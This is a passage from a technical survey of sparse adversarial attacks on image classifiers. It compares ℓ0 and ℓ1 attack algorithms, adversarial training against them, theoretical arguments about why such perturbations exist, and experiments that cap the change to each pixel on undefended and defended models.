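As expected, perturbations became denser from ℓ1 to ℓ2 to ℓ∞. Within each norm, PWCF's perturbations varied more in sparsity than APGD's. Changing the loss also shifted the distribution of sparsity, more for PWCF than for APGD. When the task was to find the smallest successful perturbation, PWCF's results also varied more than those of FAB, a specialised minimum-norm attack.

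Liang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the usual budgets. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, they estimated that the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that would change the answer was mostly well below the standard budget of 12. A budget that large allows many successful perturbations, some sparse and some dense, and the details of the search determine which one an attack returns. Every attack in the comparison of losses succeeded, because the model had no defence. The experiment therefore shows that solvers tend to find different shapes, but not that one solver can succeed against models on which another fails.

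A perturbation's shape also depends on what the attack adjusts. Most attacks adjust pixels directly, but *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) adjusts the compressed code from which an image generator produces the picture. In an analysis of 100 images, its perturbations were smoother than those of pixel-based attacks and concentrated on the main object, while the pixel-based attacks left diffuse textures over the background as well.

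Liang and colleagues infer that adversarial training with one solver, one loss and one norm exposes a model only to the patterns that combination tends to produce, so the model may learn to resist only those patterns. They did not test this directly, but the failed attempts at ℓ1 training are consistent with it.

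## How few pixels are enough to change a model's answer?

An ℓ0 budget limits only how many pixels an attacker changes. Each changed pixel can take any colour, so the budget allows the strong, isolated dots that ℓ1 attacks also tend to produce. On undefended classifiers, changing three well-chosen pixels is enough to change the answer for most CIFAR-10 images, and 20 are enough for most ImageNet images, although the right pixels are hard to find.

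### Why ordinary gradient steps fail

Finding the fewest coordinates to change would be easy for a linear model with two classes. Each coordinate can reduce the model's lead for the correct class by at most the size of its weight times the distance it can move before reaching 0 or 1. An attacker could sort the coordinates by that product, largest first, and change them in order until the lead was gone.

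In a neural network, the effect of one pixel can depend on which others have changed, so no fixed ranking of pixels is sure to find the smallest set that changes the answer. Checking every set is impractical, because a CIFAR-10 image has about 9 trillion sets of five pixels, not counting the choice of colours, and a 224×224 image has more than 10^170 sets of fifty. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest ℓ0 solution is NP-hard.

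Projected gradient descent works poorly under this budget. The ℓ0 count has no useful slope because it jumps when a coordinate first changes and then stays flat. The allowed set also isn't convex. For example, the midpoint between two perturbations that each change a different pixel changes both pixels. An early adaptation, PGD₀, takes a dense gradient step and then keeps only the largest changes. Zhong and Liu (2024) report in *Sparse-PGD* that PGD₀ tends to get stuck at a poor solution.

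There is a further problem with the gradient itself. It predicts the effect of a small change, but a sparse attack moves a pixel most of the way from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds the resulting error. Let the margin be the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so that the attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. If a pixel has C colour channels and the gradient changes at a rate of at most λ as that pixel moves, then:

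|true change in margin − predicted change| ≤ λC/2

The pixel changes stay large throughout the attack, so the bound doesn't shrink. The paper compared predictions with true changes partway through a search. Their correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and was slightly negative on an undefended one. On two adversarially trained ImageNet models, the 0.1% of pixels that looked most promising made the attack worse on average.

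### Saliency maps, one pixel and corner search

The first sparse attacks still relied on the gradient. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) ranked input coordinates by how much changing each one would raise the score of a chosen wrong class and lower the scores of the others. Their attack changed the best pair of coordinates as far as allowed, recomputed the ranking and repeated. On handwritten digits, it succeeded 97% of the time and changed about 4% of the coordinates on average, or roughly 30 of 784.

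*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2019) found that changing one pixel was enough to change the answer on about 68% of CIFAR-10 images and 16% of ImageNet images. The attack used an evolutionary algorithm and no gradients. Each candidate was a list of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour, and the algorithm combined candidates and kept those that worked better. The result made sparse attacks famous, but the networks were early ones, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models.

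SparseFool, by Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), approximates the boundary between two classes as flat, which leaves an easy linear problem to solve. It changes the most sensitive coordinate until the image reaches the flat boundary or the coordinate reaches its limit, then moves on to the next coordinate. If the model's answer still hasn't changed, it makes a new approximation. SparseFool doesn't enforce a fixed pixel count. When Zhong and Liu limited it to 20 pixels on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the network's accuracy was 17.5%, compared with 0.0% under the best attacks.

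*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes CornerSearch, an attack that doesn't use gradients. It tries each pixel at the eight extreme colours, with every channel set to 0 or 1, and ranks these changes by their measured effect on the model. It then samples combinations of them, favouring those ranked highest. The single-pixel tests alone take 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 400,000 for a 224×224 image. Zhong and Liu needed 604 minutes to run the attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

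### Random search with a simple rule

Sparse-RS, which Croce, Andriushchenko, Singh and colleagues published in 2022, takes much less computation. It searches without gradients, starting from k random pixels in random extreme colours. At each step it randomly swaps some of them for others and keeps the new set only if the loss improves. It swaps many pixels at first and only one or two near the end.

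*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a toy calculation to explain why a search should keep only changes that help the attack. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attacker, who may change 20 and succeeds only if at least 10 of those are helpful. A search that accepts every new set of pixels succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. Keeping only the improvements reduces this to about 300 steps.

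The calculation assumes that the effects of pixels add up. This was nearly true for single swaps in real networks, where the summed effects of adding one pixel and removing another correlated at 0.95 to 1.00 with the effect of doing both. Interactions between pixels make the problem hard in the worst case, but they seem to matter little for the single swaps that a search makes.

The paper's own attack, GRS, combines the two approaches. It uses the gradient to help choose which pixels to try and to set their colours, and the true loss to decide whether to keep the changes. The gradient helps most reliably in choosing the colour. On the nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the sign of the gradient picked the best of the eight extreme colours 26% to 36% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. When the attack accepted every step without checking the true loss, the share of images left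 unbroken rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

### Separating where from how much

Sparse-PGD keeps the gradient but splits the perturbation in two:

δ = p × m, multiplied pixel by pixel

The mask m is 1 for the pixels to change and 0 for the rest, and p holds a proposed colour change for every pixel. The only limit on p is the valid pixel range, so the attack can update p with the sign steps of an ordinary ℓ∞ attack.

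The mask contains only zeros and ones, so gradient ascent can't adjust it directly. Instead, the attack gives each pixel a continuous score, adjusts the scores by gradient ascent, and sets the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores. A pixel's score can therefore rise while the pixel is still outside the mask. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the attack hasn't succeeded, it draws new scores at random.

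One version of the attack updates the proposed colours of only the selected pixels, while the other updates every pixel's proposed colour, weighted by that pixel's score. Zhong and Liu found that the two versions succeed on different images, so they combined both with Sparse-RS into a test, sparse-AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds.

### A smooth substitute for the count

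σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack. It replaces the ℓ0 count with a function that has a slope:

ℓ0(δ) ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a coordinate, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. Small changes therefore still add a little to the count, and gradient descent can push them towards zero. The attack minimises this count divided by the number of coordinates D, plus a loss that is at least 1 while the model's answer is right and 0 once it is wrong.

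1. Start with δ = 0, a step size η = 1 and a threshold τ = 0.3.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss plus the smooth count divided by D.
3. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry, so that the largest becomes 1.
4. Move δ against the gradient by η, and clip the image to the valid pixel range.
5. Set every change smaller than τ to exactly zero.
6. Reduce η according to a fixed schedule.
7. If the model's answer is now wrong, raise τ by 0.01η to force a sparser solution. Otherwise lower τ by the same amount.
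8. If the answer is wrong and δ changes fewer coordinates than the best perturbation so far, save it.
9. Return to step 2, for 1,000 rounds in total.

Much of the perturbations' sparsity comes from the threshold in step 5. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the median perturbation changed 32 of 3,072 coordinates. Without the threshold, it changed 3,070, nearly all by tiny amounts.

On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-18, the σ-zero attack changed a median of 5 coordinates and took about one second per image. The attack that came closest to matching its small perturbations changed a median of 7 and took 232 seconds per image. That attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary back toward the original image.

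### How many pixels suffice on undefended models

The table shows the accuracy of undefended classifiers under attack. ResNet, PreActResNet and WideResNet are families of convolutional networks, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The pixel figures for the PreActResNet-18 and the ResNet-50 come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, those for ImageNet-100 from Zhong and Liu, and the coordinate figures from Cinà and colleagues.

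| Images and model | Attack | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | sparse-AutoAttack | 3 pixels | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | sparse-AutoAttack | 5 pixels | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | sparse-AutoAttack | 10 pixels | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | σ-zero | 24 coordinates | 0.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | sparse-AutoAttack | 20 pixels | 17.6% |
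| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | sparse-AutoAttack | 50 pixels | 2.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | sparse-AutoAttack | 100 pixels | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | σ-zero | 24 coordinates | 17.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | σ-zero | 50 coordinates | 4.1% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-34 | sparse-AutoAttack | 200 pixels | 0.0% |

Changing a model's answer takes more pixels in a larger image, but a smaller share of the total. Ten pixels are about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, and 100 pixels are 0.2% of a 224×224 image.

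Each pixel has three coordinates, one for each color channel, so an attacker with a budget of five pixels can change up to 15 coordinates. The median σ-zero perturbation changed five coordinates, which may lie in as few as two pixels, on both the WideResNet and the ImageNet ResNet-18. These medians include images that the model already got wrong, which count as zero. Including them makes little difference for the WideResNet, whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 95%. The ImageNet model's listed clean accuracy is 76.5%, so about a quarter of its images count as zero. Its median for correctly classified images must therefore be higher than five, though still below 24.

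The choice of unit probably also explains why results seem to conflict over which attack is best. Cinà and colleagues counted coordinates, gave σ-zero 1,000 steps, and found that it beat Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD in 17 of 18 comparisons. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counted pixels, which σ-zero doesn't try to minimise, and ran every attack for much longer. In that test, σ-zero left 26.7% of images unbroken at five pixels on the PreActResNet-18, compared with 5.7% for sparse-AutoAttack.

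All of these figures are still upper bounds on the true accuracy. Adding GRS to sparse-AutoAttack lowered the five-pixel figure from 5.7% to 5.0%.

### Hiding the dots, or gathering them

A few pixels in extreme colours are easy to see, especially against a plain background. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* therefore limits the change to each pixel according to how much the colours vary among its immediate neighbours. It measures this variation horizontally and vertically, and uses the smaller figure. In a clear sky both figures are near zero, so the attack can hardly change anything. Beside a vertical edge, the colours vary a lot horizontally but little vertically, so the limit is again small. The attack can make larger changes in textured areas such as grass or fur, where an odd pixel stands out less.

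An attacker needs to change more pixels when each one can change only slightly. Zhong and Liu attacked their undefended ImageNet-100 network with a "watermark" of fixed shape. The attack could choose the watermark's position and content, within a cap on how much each pixel changed. With a circle of 208 pixels and a cap of 8/255, the network kept 44.2% accuracy. Raising the cap to 64/255 cut accuracy to 8.8%. A letter A of 1,747 pixels cut it to 2.0% even at 8/255.

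Group-sparse attacks count regions instead of single pixels. Their designers often want to learn which parts of an image a model depends on, and scattered dots reveal little about that. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, cover the image with overlapping windows and penalise the number of windows that contain any change:

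penalty = Σ over windows of [ 1 − exp(−(sum of squared changes in the window) / 2σ²) ]

For small σ, each window counts as 0 if nothing in it has changed and as about 1 otherwise. Because the windows overlap, this penalty favours changes to adjacent pixels. With 2×2 windows placed at every position, four scattered pixels touch 16 windows, while a 2×2 block touches nine. The attack can therefore find the position and outline of a region by itself. A second penalty keeps the largest change small. The attack reached a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it has no fixed budget, so the size of its perturbations is more informative than the success rate.

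To perturb groups of pixels, Sparse-PGD's mask selects positions at which to place a shape, such as a row, a square or a star. The algorithm scores these positions instead of individual pixels, and the rest of it stays the same.

### Training against sparse attacks

Zhong and Liu used Sparse-PGD to adversarially train models on CIFAR-10, with 20 attack steps per training step. Their better model had 89.8% accuracy on clean images and 61.7% when sparse-AutoAttack could change up to 20 pixels per image. Under the same attack, models trained with PGD₀ had less than 5% accuracy, and the best model trained on ℓ1-bounded perturbations had 16.9%.

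The trained models resist gradient-based attacks far better than random search. The better model kept more than 80% accuracy against Sparse-PGD alone, but Sparse-RS alone cut its accuracy to 61.8%. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that the gradient's ranking of pixels had become slightly worse than random on this model. Part of the apparent robustness therefore comes from misleading gradients, a problem known as gradient masking.

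Running twenty attack steps per training step takes a lot of computation, but Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* that cutting them to one reduced the robust accuracy of Zhong and Liu's simpler training method from 36.2% to 0.0%. This is catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist only the weak attack it trains on. One-step perturbations even raised one such model's accuracy, from 77.5% on clean images to 90.4%.

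Catastrophic overfitting also occurs in ℓ∞ training, where the one-step attack makes changes of the wrong size. To test whether this also explains it in ℓ0 training, Zhong and colleagues scaled the one-step perturbations down to various fractions of their strength. The same model's accuracy never fell below 69%, although sparse-AutoAttack could fool it on every image. The one-step attack was changing the wrong pixels, which rescaling could not correct.

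The instability has a deeper cause in how the worst perturbation moves as the model learns. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two nearby settings of the model's parameters, and δ₁ and δ₂ the worst perturbations for each. Under smoothness assumptions on the model's outputs, the gradients that drive training can differ by at most:

A·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B·‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4L

A, B and L are constants that depend on the model. The first term shrinks to zero as the two settings approach each other, but the second may not. Under ℓ∞, two perturbations within 8/255 of an image are always close to each other. Under ℓ0, a tiny update to the model can shift the worst perturbation to entirely different pixels, and the training gradient may change abruptly as a result. The formula gives only an upper bound, but measurements agreed with it. The loss curved more sharply for a one-pixel budget than for the usual budgets in the other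 three norms.

Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss in two ways. They replace all-or-nothing labels with soft labels, which give some probability to other classes, and they mix the loss on attacked images with the loss on clean ones. Mixing alone reached 2.6% robust accuracy and soft labels alone reached 29.3%. Using both, with random noise added to the training images, reached 63.0% after 50 minutes of training. The same techniques with 20 attack steps reached 65.5%, but training took more than five hours.

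These figures are probably much too high, and Zhong and Liu's own tests with groups of pixels show why. Their better CIFAR-10 model kept 61.7% accuracy when the attack could change any 20 pixels, but only 46.7% when it could change two 3×3 blocks. Two such blocks contain 18 pixels, so every one of those perturbations also fits within the 20-pixel limit, and the model's true robust accuracy at 20 pixels can't exceed 46.7%. The gap is far larger on ImageNet-100, where a model trained against sparse attacks kept 61.2% accuracy at 200 pixels but only 10.0% against two 10×10 blocks, which also contain 200 pixels.

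The scattered-pixel attacks could have formed these blocks but didn't find them. Restricting the search to blocks leaves far fewer options, which seems to have made the successful ones easier to find. Zhong and colleagues used the same scattered-pixel test for their faster method, so their 63.0% may be inflated in the same way. Training on blocks does help against them, raising the CIFAR-10 figure from 46.7% to 72.3%.

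### Are sparse adversarial examples inevitable?

Some theorists have argued that any model must have small sets of pixels that can change its answer. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argued this most directly in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance*. Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two lists differ, so it is the same as the ℓ0 count.

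Suppose a classifier has m classes and each class score is a linear function of the input. An attacker wants to change a picture of a cat so that it receives exactly the same scores as some picture of a truck. Changing any m coordinates gives m equations, one per score, in m unknowns, and these normally have a solution. Ten coordinates would then be enough for ten classes, however large the image. Many networks are linear within each of many small regions, so the calculation is repeated as the input moves from one region to the next.

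This argument gives a reason to expect such examples but does not guarantee them. It assumes that the equations remain solvable along the way, and the solution may require pixel values far outside the range from 0 to 1, so that the attacker must spread the change over more coordinates. The number of classes also predicts the measurements poorly. Cinà and colleagues found a median of five coordinates both for an undefended model with ten classes and for one with 1,000. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer needs only one score to overtake another, so fewer coordinates can suffice. A CIFAR-10 model with the same ten classes, but trained on ℓ1-bounded perturbations, had a median of 32.

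The other line of argument uses the concentration of measure in high-dimensional spaces. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a synthetic task with two classes, each spread evenly over a sphere. They proved that if a classifier errs on a fixed fraction of a sphere in D dimensions, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√D. With 500 dimensions, a radius of 1 and errors on 1% of the sphere, the bound is about 0.1. The theorem bounds ℓ2 distance, not the number of coordinates that have to change.

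Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) did cover ℓ0, in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* They treat images as points in the cube [0,1]^D and consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. For a random image from that class, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong already or can be fooled by changing at most k coordinates is at least:

1 − 2V·exp(−k²/D)

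V is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube, on a scale where images spread evenly over the cube have a density of 1. The theorem holds for every classifier. If V is 1 and D is 3,072, changing 66 coordinates is enough for at least half of the images.

The theorem's guarantee depends on V, which is enormous for real images. If the images of a class were spread evenly over a smaller box in which each of the 3,072 coordinates covers 72% of its range, V would be about e^1000. Real photographs fill far less of the cube than that. Even with this box, the theorem guarantees nothing of interest unless about 1,750 coordinates, more than half the image, can change, so it can't explain why five are enough in practice.

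Data are localised if nearly all of them lie in a tiny part of the input space. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues implies that a classifier can resist many changed coordinates only if the data are localised. In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) showed that localised data can make robust classifiers possible if the classes are far enough apart.

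Suppose, for example, that each class fits in its own box, with an allowed range for each coordinate, and that any two boxes have non-overlapping ranges in at least 2k + 1 coordinates. The classifier counts how many of an image's coordinates fall outside each box and picks the class with the fewest. An unaltered image has none outside its own box and at least 2k + 1 outside any other. After an attacker changes k coordinates, the image has at most k outside its own box and at least k + 1 outside any other, so the answer stays correct.

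Pal and colleagues built a classifier on this idea and improved the best certified robustness to sparse attacks on two collections of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Colour photographs are much harder to fit into boxes, because a cat can appear anywhere in the frame, in any light and in many colours. The geometry of the cube still allows them to be localised and separated enough in some other way, but whether they are remains an open question.

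## Do successful attacks need large changes at a few points?

Attacks that can change only a handful of pixels often succeed, and ℓ1 attacks, which can spread their change over any number of pixels, usually make large changes at a few pixels too. Neither result shows that large changes are necessary, because fainter changes to more pixels might also have worked, and the attack may not have searched for them. The direct test is to limit how much each pixel can change and measure how often the attack still succeeds.

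Shirian and colleagues ran this test in 2026. They kept the ℓ1 budget B fixed and added a cap c on the change to any single coordinate, so that a perturbation had to satisfy:

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c and x + δ in [0,1]^D

B was 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet. The cap started at 1, which has no effect because no coordinate can move further than that anyway. It was then lowered to 64/255 and halved five times, to 2/255. Smaller caps force an attack to spread its changes over more coordinates. An attack that uses the full budget of 4 must change at least 128 coordinates under a cap of 8/255, and at least 510 under a cap of 2/255.

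They tested ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its own ℓ1 limit as it searches for the smallest successful perturbation. Each attack ran for 100 steps and kept its usual loss and update rule. Only the projection changed. For a proposed perturbation v, the capped version returns:

zᵢ = clip( sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), from max(−c, −xᵢ) to min(c, 1 − xᵢ) )

This is the earlier exact ℓ1 projection with narrower limits on each coordinate, and λ again keeps the total within the budget.

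Suppose an image has four coordinates, all at 0.5, with a budget of 0.4 and a cap of 0.15. The attack step produces changes of (0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.05). The projection sets λ to 0.1 and returns (0.15, 0.15, 0.1, 0), which uses the whole budget. Without the cap, it would return (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0). Trimming that result to the cap would leave (0.15, 0.1, 0, 0), which uses only 0.25 of the 0.4 budget.

### Undefended models

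For each model and attack, Shirian and colleagues chose the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. The table lists that cap, then the success rates without and with it. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but fall into 100 classes, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

| Images and model | ℓ1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255: 96.0% → 92.7% | 32/255: 90.8% → 88.6% | 16/255: 96.0% → 92.3% |
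| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255: 96.9% → 93.0% | 32/255: 89.3% → 88.1% | 16/255: 96.4% → 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255: 97.5% → 93.9% | 32/255: 93.3% → 91.8% | 8/255: 96.2% → 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 2/255: 97.4% → 98.3% | 8/255: 91.4% → 87.3% | 2/255: 92.2% → 89.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255: 89.0% → 85.0% | 8/255: 86.3% → 83.4% | 8/255: 89.7% → 88.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4/255: 63.5% → 67.3% | 8/255: 71.1% → 68.3% | 16/255: 76.0% → 74.0% |

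All 18 settings reached the 95% mark at a cap of 32/255 or less. The medians across settings were 97% of attack success kept, an 80% fall in peak change, and a 177% rise in effective support. Effective support rose by only 31% for SLIDE on two of the CIFAR models, but by more than 1,000% for ℓ1-APGD on the CIFAR-100 WideResNet.

Most successes on these models therefore don't need large changes, although some do. Loosening the requirement from 95% to 90% left the median cap at 8/255. Tightening it to 99% raised the cap in 16 of the 18 settings and brought the median to 32/255.

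Shirian and colleagues also ran every setting at half the budget. From the half budget to the full one, the chosen cap tightened in ten settings, stayed the same in eight and never loosened. A plausible reason is that a larger budget leaves more to spread over other coordinates once the best ones can't be changed further. Croce and Hein used a budget of 12 for CIFAR-10, three times as large, so the caps in the table may be looser than those from a test at the usual ℓ1 budget.

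### Spreading the change, or making less of it?

A capped perturbation could have a lower peak just because it is smaller overall. To check this, Shirian and colleagues measured the ℓ1 size of each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that size as its budget. The table shows the medians.

| Images and attack | Peak, capped | Peak, uncapped | Effective support, capped | Effective support, uncapped |
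|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1-APGD | 0.063 | 0.306 | 90 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 0.126 | 0.285 | 55 | 38 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1-APGD | 0.016 | 0.457 | 1,770 | 215 |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 0.031 | 0.154 | 981 | 502 |

The perturbations still differ in shape when they are the same size, so the capped attacks distribute the change differently. The uncapped reruns succeeded on 97% to more than 99% of the images on which the capped attack had succeeded, so nearly all of these images have at least two successful perturbations of the same ℓ1 size, one with strong dots and one without. Because the comparison excludes images on which the capped attack failed, it can't show which version is stronger in general.

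The capped perturbations are still sparse. On CIFAR-10, an effective support of 90 is about 3% of the 3,072 coordinates, and the median capped ℓ1-APGD perturbation had 99% of its change in the top 5% of coordinates. On ImageNet, 1,770 coordinates are about 1% of a 224×224 image. These attacks can succeed without large changes at individual coordinates, but the experiment doesn't show that they could succeed without sparsity, because the small ℓ1 budget rules out a strong change to the whole image.

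Lower peaks also brought the altered images closer to the originals as measured by LPIPS and DISTS, which compare the features that neural networks extract from two images. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the chosen cap reduced the median LPIPS distance by 68% for ℓ1-APGD, 38% for FMN and 26% for SLIDE. The reductions in DISTS were 62%, 33% and 18%. Both distances also fell when only images on which the capped and uncapped attacks both succeeded were compared. No people judged the images, so these figures are indirect evidence of how visible the changes are.

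### Why trimming a finished attack gives the wrong answer

A cheaper way to study large changes would be to run an ordinary ℓ1 attack and trim its peaks at the end. Shirian and colleagues tried this on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images that the undefended ResNet-18 classifies correctly, with a cap of 16/255:

| Attack | Trimmed afterwards | Optimised under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN | 3.8% | 91.9% |

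The FMN attack hardly depends on its peaks, provided that it can move the lost change to other coordinates while it is still searching. The trimmed results alone would wrongly suggest that it depends almost entirely on the peaks.

The gap is probably larger for FMN because FMN, a minimum-norm attack, stops close to the point where the model's answer flips, so removing almost any part of the perturbation flips the answer back. ℓ1-APGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, which often takes the input some distance past that point.

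As with filtering frequencies out of a finished attack, a failure after trimming shows only that this particular perturbation needed the missing part.

### How good was the uncapped baseline?

ℓ1-APGD succeeded more often with a cap than without one in two rows of the table. The largest gap was on the ViT, where its success rate was 63.5% uncapped and 78.8% under a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation within the cap is also allowed without it, so a perfect search would succeed at least as often uncapped. The uncapped search must therefore have missed successful perturbations that the capped search found.

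This matters because the 95% mark is relative to each attack's own uncapped result. On the ViT, that result was weak, and the attack reached 106% of it at the chosen cap of 4/255. But this was only 85% of the 78.8% that the same attack reached at 32/255, which would have fallen short of the mark.

More search runs narrowed a similar gap on the ImageNet ResNet-50. Over 700 images, a cap of 64/255 beat no cap by 4.0 percentage points after one run and by 2.0 points after five. Shirian and colleagues didn't repeat this check on the ViT.

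The baseline is more reliable on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where ℓ1-APGD without a cap fooled the model on 96.2% of 1,000 images. The ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, fooled it on 98.5%. Giving ℓ1-APGD five restarts instead of one raised its success both with and without the cap, and the capped attack still succeeded 95.8% as often as the uncapped one. The main finding for undefended models therefore seems reliable, but a better search could shift individual caps by a step or two.

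### Would an ℓ∞ test find the same weakness?

The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR images and 4/255 for ImageNet. The chosen cap is no larger than the usual budget in eight of the 18 settings, six on CIFAR and two on ImageNet. In those settings, a standard ℓ∞ test's search space includes every perturbation the capped attack returned, so the test could expose the same weakness. This is an inference from the main results of Shirian and colleagues, who did not run ℓ∞ attacks for comparison.

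Five of the eight settings involve ℓ1-APGD, which reached the 95% mark within the usual ℓ∞ budget on every undefended model except the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Some settings outside the eight also overlap heavily with the ℓ∞ set. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ℓ1-APGD and FMN each kept about 90% of their success under an ℓ∞ cap of 8/255. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, SLIDE kept 88% and FMN 92% under a cap of 4/255.

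For undefended models this overlap matters little in practice, because an ℓ∞ test breaks them completely anyway. RobustBench lists an undefended WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. An ℓ∞ attacker can make a total change of up to 96 on such an image, while the capped ℓ1 attacks used at most 4. Whether an ℓ∞ test misses concentrated attacks matters mainly for models that already have some ℓ∞ robustness.

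### Defended models respond differently

Shirian and colleagues tested four adversarially trained models with ℓ1-APGD and SLIDE, at the same budgets as before. One is Croce and Hein's ℓ1-trained network, and another was trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. The other two are ℓ∞-trained versions of the transformer XCiT-S12, from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022). The table shows the tightest cap at which each attack kept 95% of its success.

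| Images and model | Norms in training | ℓ1-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | ℓ1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 | ℓ∞ | no cap | 64/255 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | ℓ∞ | no cap | 4/255 |

On both XCiT models, ℓ1-APGD kept less than 95% of its successes at every cap tested. Even with a cap of 64/255, eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR, it lost more than a tenth of them. On the undefended models, caps of 2/255 to 16/255 were enough for it to keep 95%.

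The two attacks give very different results on the ImageNet XCiT, but SLIDE's result is weak evidence. SLIDE fooled the model on only 44 of 731 images (6%), while ℓ1-APGD fooled it on 152. Losing three of SLIDE's 44 successes would have been enough to rule out a cap. Because SLIDE is the weaker attack here, its result describes the few images that are easiest to break, and we can infer little from it about the model as a whole.

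The results for the other defended models also rest on few successful attacks. On both PreActResNet-18 models, the attacks succeeded on 8% to 13% of images, so the results with caps describe only the images closest to being misclassified. The cap also made little difference on the model trained on three norms. A cap of 64/255 lowered the median peak by 9% for ℓ1-APGD and 1% for SLIDE, which means that most successful perturbations had few changes much larger than 64/255 even without the cap.

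ℓ∞ training may reward concentration for a simple reason. The model has practised on faint changes to every coordinate, so small changes have lost much of their effect, and a strong change to a few coordinates lies outside anything it trained on. The XCiT for CIFAR-10 keeps 56.14% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, according to RobustBench, even though those attacks may alter the whole image.

A second explanation involves the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) found that ℓ∞ adversarial training closely matches training with a penalty on the gradient's ℓ1 norm. ℓ1 penalties tend to shrink many small entries towards zero and leave a few large ones, and an uneven gradient makes concentrated changes more effective.

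Some measurements fit this account. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proposed that ℓ∞ training makes attributions sparser, where an attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the model's answer. *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) found that adversarial training raised the attributions' Gini index, a measure of inequality, from 0.63 to 0.94 on ImageNet-100 but only from 0.61 to 0.67 on CIFAR-100. The effect may therefore be too small on CIFAR images to explain the result for the CIFAR-10 XCiT.

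The ℓ∞-trained models are also transformers, while the other defended models are convolutional, so the difference may come from the architecture rather than the training norm. ℓ1-APGD did better with a cap on the undefended ViT, which gives some reason to doubt that attacks on transformers in general need large changes at a few points. A cleaner test would train separate copies of one architecture against different norms and sweep the cap on each.

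### More evidence from capped attacks on defended models

*Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) adds three stronger defended models to the comparison. Shirian and Vadaei ran ℓ1-APGD and FMN in two ways. The first was the conventional ℓ1 test, with budgets of 12 on CIFAR and 60 on ImageNet. The second capped the change to each coordinate at about 12/255 but allowed an average change of 4/255 per coordinate, for a total budget of about 48 on a CIFAR image.

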